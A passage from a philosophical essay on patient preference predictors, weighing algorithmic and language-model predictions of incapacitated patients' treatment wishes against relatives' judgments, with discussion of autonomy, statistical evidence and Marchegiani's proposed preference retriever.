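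All of these studies score predictions against what people say about an imagined future. Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can test predictions much better. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and if doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They suggest recording the preferences of people who are close to losing capacity and comparing these with predictions made from earlier data.

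Even a sincere answer may rest on a mistake. In the Swiss data, only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to hospital discharge after resuscitation outside a hospital. A predictor that matches their answers exactly will reproduce any preference that depends on a wrong estimate.

Developers also have to decide what to predict, and only some of the options are facts about the patient's mind. A post on a BMJ blog describes a team that wanted to build a resuscitation predictor and found several possible targets: the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the instruction the patient and doctor would have agreed on after talking, or whether staff would actually attempt resuscitation.

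### Evidence about other people

Suppose a predictor finds that 90% of women like S would refuse further feeding. Many people would be uneasy about removing the tube on that basis, even if they would accept the word of a husband who is right less often. Sharadin (2024), in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares this to criminal sentencing. Intuitively, a sentence should depend on what disposes this offender to commit another crime, not on a correlation between race and reoffending. Similarly, a decision about resuscitation should depend on what disposes this patient to want it.

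The law has a similar problem with bare statistical evidence. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 100 of them bought tickets, a spectator picked at random has probably not paid, but few people think a court should find against her on that evidence alone. One explanation is that the statistic would be the same if she were one of the hundred who paid. The figure for women like S has the same defect, since it would still be 90% if S were among the other 10%. Any memory her husband has of what she said about a neighbour in a coma would probably be different if she had wanted something else. That makes it evidence about S in particular, which the statistic is not, although the memory may be less reliable.

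In 2018 Sharadin considered another source of the unease, which is that predicting a person's most intimate wishes from her demographic traits seems to imply that those traits caused them. The philosopher Stephen John agreed with Sharadin that this worry is mistaken, because one can predict from a correlation without assuming any cause. A doctor who predicts measles from spots inside the cheeks doesn't think that the spots cause measles.

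John thought the real issue was whether the patient endorsed the preference. Facts outside people's control cause many of their preferences. A woman who grew up among churchgoers may have got her views on life support from them, but she can still act autonomously on those views if she endorses them. On a strong version of this position, a surrogate should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient considered or would have considered, and these would rarely include other people's survey answers.

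What someone endorses can differ from what they would actually choose. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from consenting to drugs given through a vein. They agree with a critic, Schwan, that a predictor should look for the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it in a panic. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes success harder to measure, because a system that correctly predicted every refusal might still fail to identify the ones she regretted.

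### Whether the predictor has to understand

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that accuracy isn't enough because a prediction can be right by chance. In their view, respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her reasoning, which requires knowing her life and relationships well. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect someone's autonomy. They still called for tests of a predictor, and later helped develop the Swiss one. Two other critics, Gligorov and Randall, hold that good predictions require a model of the patient's beliefs, desires and fears in a medical setting, and of how these affect one another.

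Earp and colleagues reply that this holds the algorithm to a higher standard than the family. Suppose a grandfather has told his daughter that he doesn't want treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. She may have no idea why he chose that figure, but nobody would say she fails to respect him by reporting it. Many patients can't explain their preferences when doctors ask, so there may be no clearly stated reasoning for anyone to understand.

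The reply works when the patient has already answered the question, because his daughter can report his answer without understanding it. She needs to know why he gave that answer when he faces a situation he didn't mention, such as a 30% chance of recovery with certain loss of sight. She might expect him to refuse treatment if he feared being a burden, but to accept it if he had simply read that patients with less than a 25% chance rarely wake up.

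A similar dispute concerns causes. Rzepiński and colleagues contrast the P4 with gene therapies, whose developers know the molecular mechanism. They want certainty that a decision matches the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate could offer certainty either, and that in medicine it is often more important to know that something works than why, as it was with aspirin. Unlike a drug trial, a P4 would learn only from records. But the doctor who consults it wants to find out what the patient prefers, not change it, and a correlation is enough for that, just as a barometer is enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The correlation is reliable only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and a case involving an unusual injury or a new treatment may not.

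Some philosophers deny that predicting a patient's choice is a way to respect her autonomy. Annoni argues that autonomy requires the patient's own actual consent, which no prediction can supply. This objection applies to a husband's prediction as much as to a machine's. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support the P4, answer in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025) that respect comes in degrees. If the patient can't choose, the next best thing is to follow her advance directive, and after that, to follow the values she held when she could.

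### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the proposal faces a dilemma. If the patient's emails, messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, the family should read that evidence, and the model is unnecessary. If they don't, the model will base its answer on patterns in other people's text. That answer is no more personal than a population survey, but it looks personal, especially if it sounds like the patient.

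Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. A P4 would predict that she doesn't want life support, but reading her message would show this more clearly, along with its date and context. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 gives an equally confident answer that has no basis.

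In the version that Marchegiani considers most realistic, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she told a friend in confidence that she was having doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model that learns from how often she wrote something will probably give the church's answer, and so will her parents, who heard the same thing. Only the friend is likely to get it right, but in most US states the friend would come after the parents on the list of people who may decide for her.

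Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search Alice's records and show her own statements word for word, with dates and links, sorted into those for and against treatment. Nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to the text that produced it, and the retriever would solve this problem. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that justifies its prediction by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. Unless the developers add a search, the P4 may invent such a citation, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers invented their reasons for choosing stockings. But quoting people exactly puts their privacy at risk, because a search for Alice's views on life support might also show her husband evidence of an affair.

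The dilemma leaves out evidence that supports a conclusion without stating it. The woman who gave up dairy may never have written about leather jackets, but her brother can work out what she would say about them. Marchegiani's own example of a search result includes such evidence, listing Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might refuse treatment, and an email telling new colleagues that her faith matters to her among the signs that she might want it. Neither is about life support, so the retriever has to sort them using what donors and religious people generally think, the kind of population-level knowledge Marchegiani objects to in the P4.

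A relative who reads the list has to do the same. Nearly every inference about a person combines facts about her with beliefs about people in general, so relying on general patterns doesn't by itself disqualify a prediction. A retriever lets the family see which facts were used and reject a bad inference, but a P4 might draw better inferences than the family would. Nobody has yet compared a P4, a retriever and relatives on the same patients.

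### What a less accurate husband adds

Suppose a future predictor correctly identifies what 80% of patients like S would want, and husbands do so for 68%. S's husband might still contribute something that the predictor doesn't.

He can say why she would want the feeding to stop. If his reason is correct, he understands her in the sense premise 2 requires, and the doctors can use the reason to work out what would change her mind. But he could give a fluent reason that is wrong. Doctors can partly check it by asking what else she did that fits it, and whether her parents remember anything that doesn't.

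The husband is also answerable for the decision. The parents can challenge him, a court can overrule him, and he has to live with what he chose. Starke and Jox think this matters most at the end of life, where nobody will ever learn whether the decision was right. They also fear that relatives will hand the decision to a machine to escape the distress. Answerability is a good reason to keep a human in charge, but it isn't a form of understanding, since a court-appointed guardian who has never met S would be just as answerable as the husband.

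Their shared life is harder to classify. It has given him evidence that nobody wrote down, such as how she behaved when her grandmother was dying, and it may have given him the humane understanding that Olivia Bailey describes. It also gives him a claim to be heard as her husband, which he would have even if he had misread her for years. Patients don't all give that claim the same weight. Earp and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

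Finally, S's husband may notice that her situation differs from the one she had in mind. Suppose S once said, "Never put me on a feeding tube," after visiting her 91-year-old grandmother, who had advanced dementia. A month after S's collapse, the doctors think that she has a fair chance of waking up and would need the tube for perhaps six weeks. A predictor that has learned her sentence may answer "no". Her husband, who drove her home that evening, may realise that she was talking about a life with no prospect of recovery. This is understanding, since he knows which facts her wish depended on. Critics of prediction have the same ability in mind when they point to novel utterances, though here S says nothing and only the circumstances are new.

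Current predictors are weak at this. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticises them for ignoring factors specific to the setting, the time and the patient's relationships. Its example is intensive care after acute brain injury, where decisions can't wait. But relatives sometimes miss these factors too, and a language model given the grandmother's whole story might account for them. One could test relatives and models with pairs of scenarios that differ in a single detail, such as whether the tube is permanent, and count how often the prediction changes when the patient's own answer does. A husband who predicted "no" for both when his wife's answers differed would know her general opinion of feeding tubes, but not what about them frightened her.
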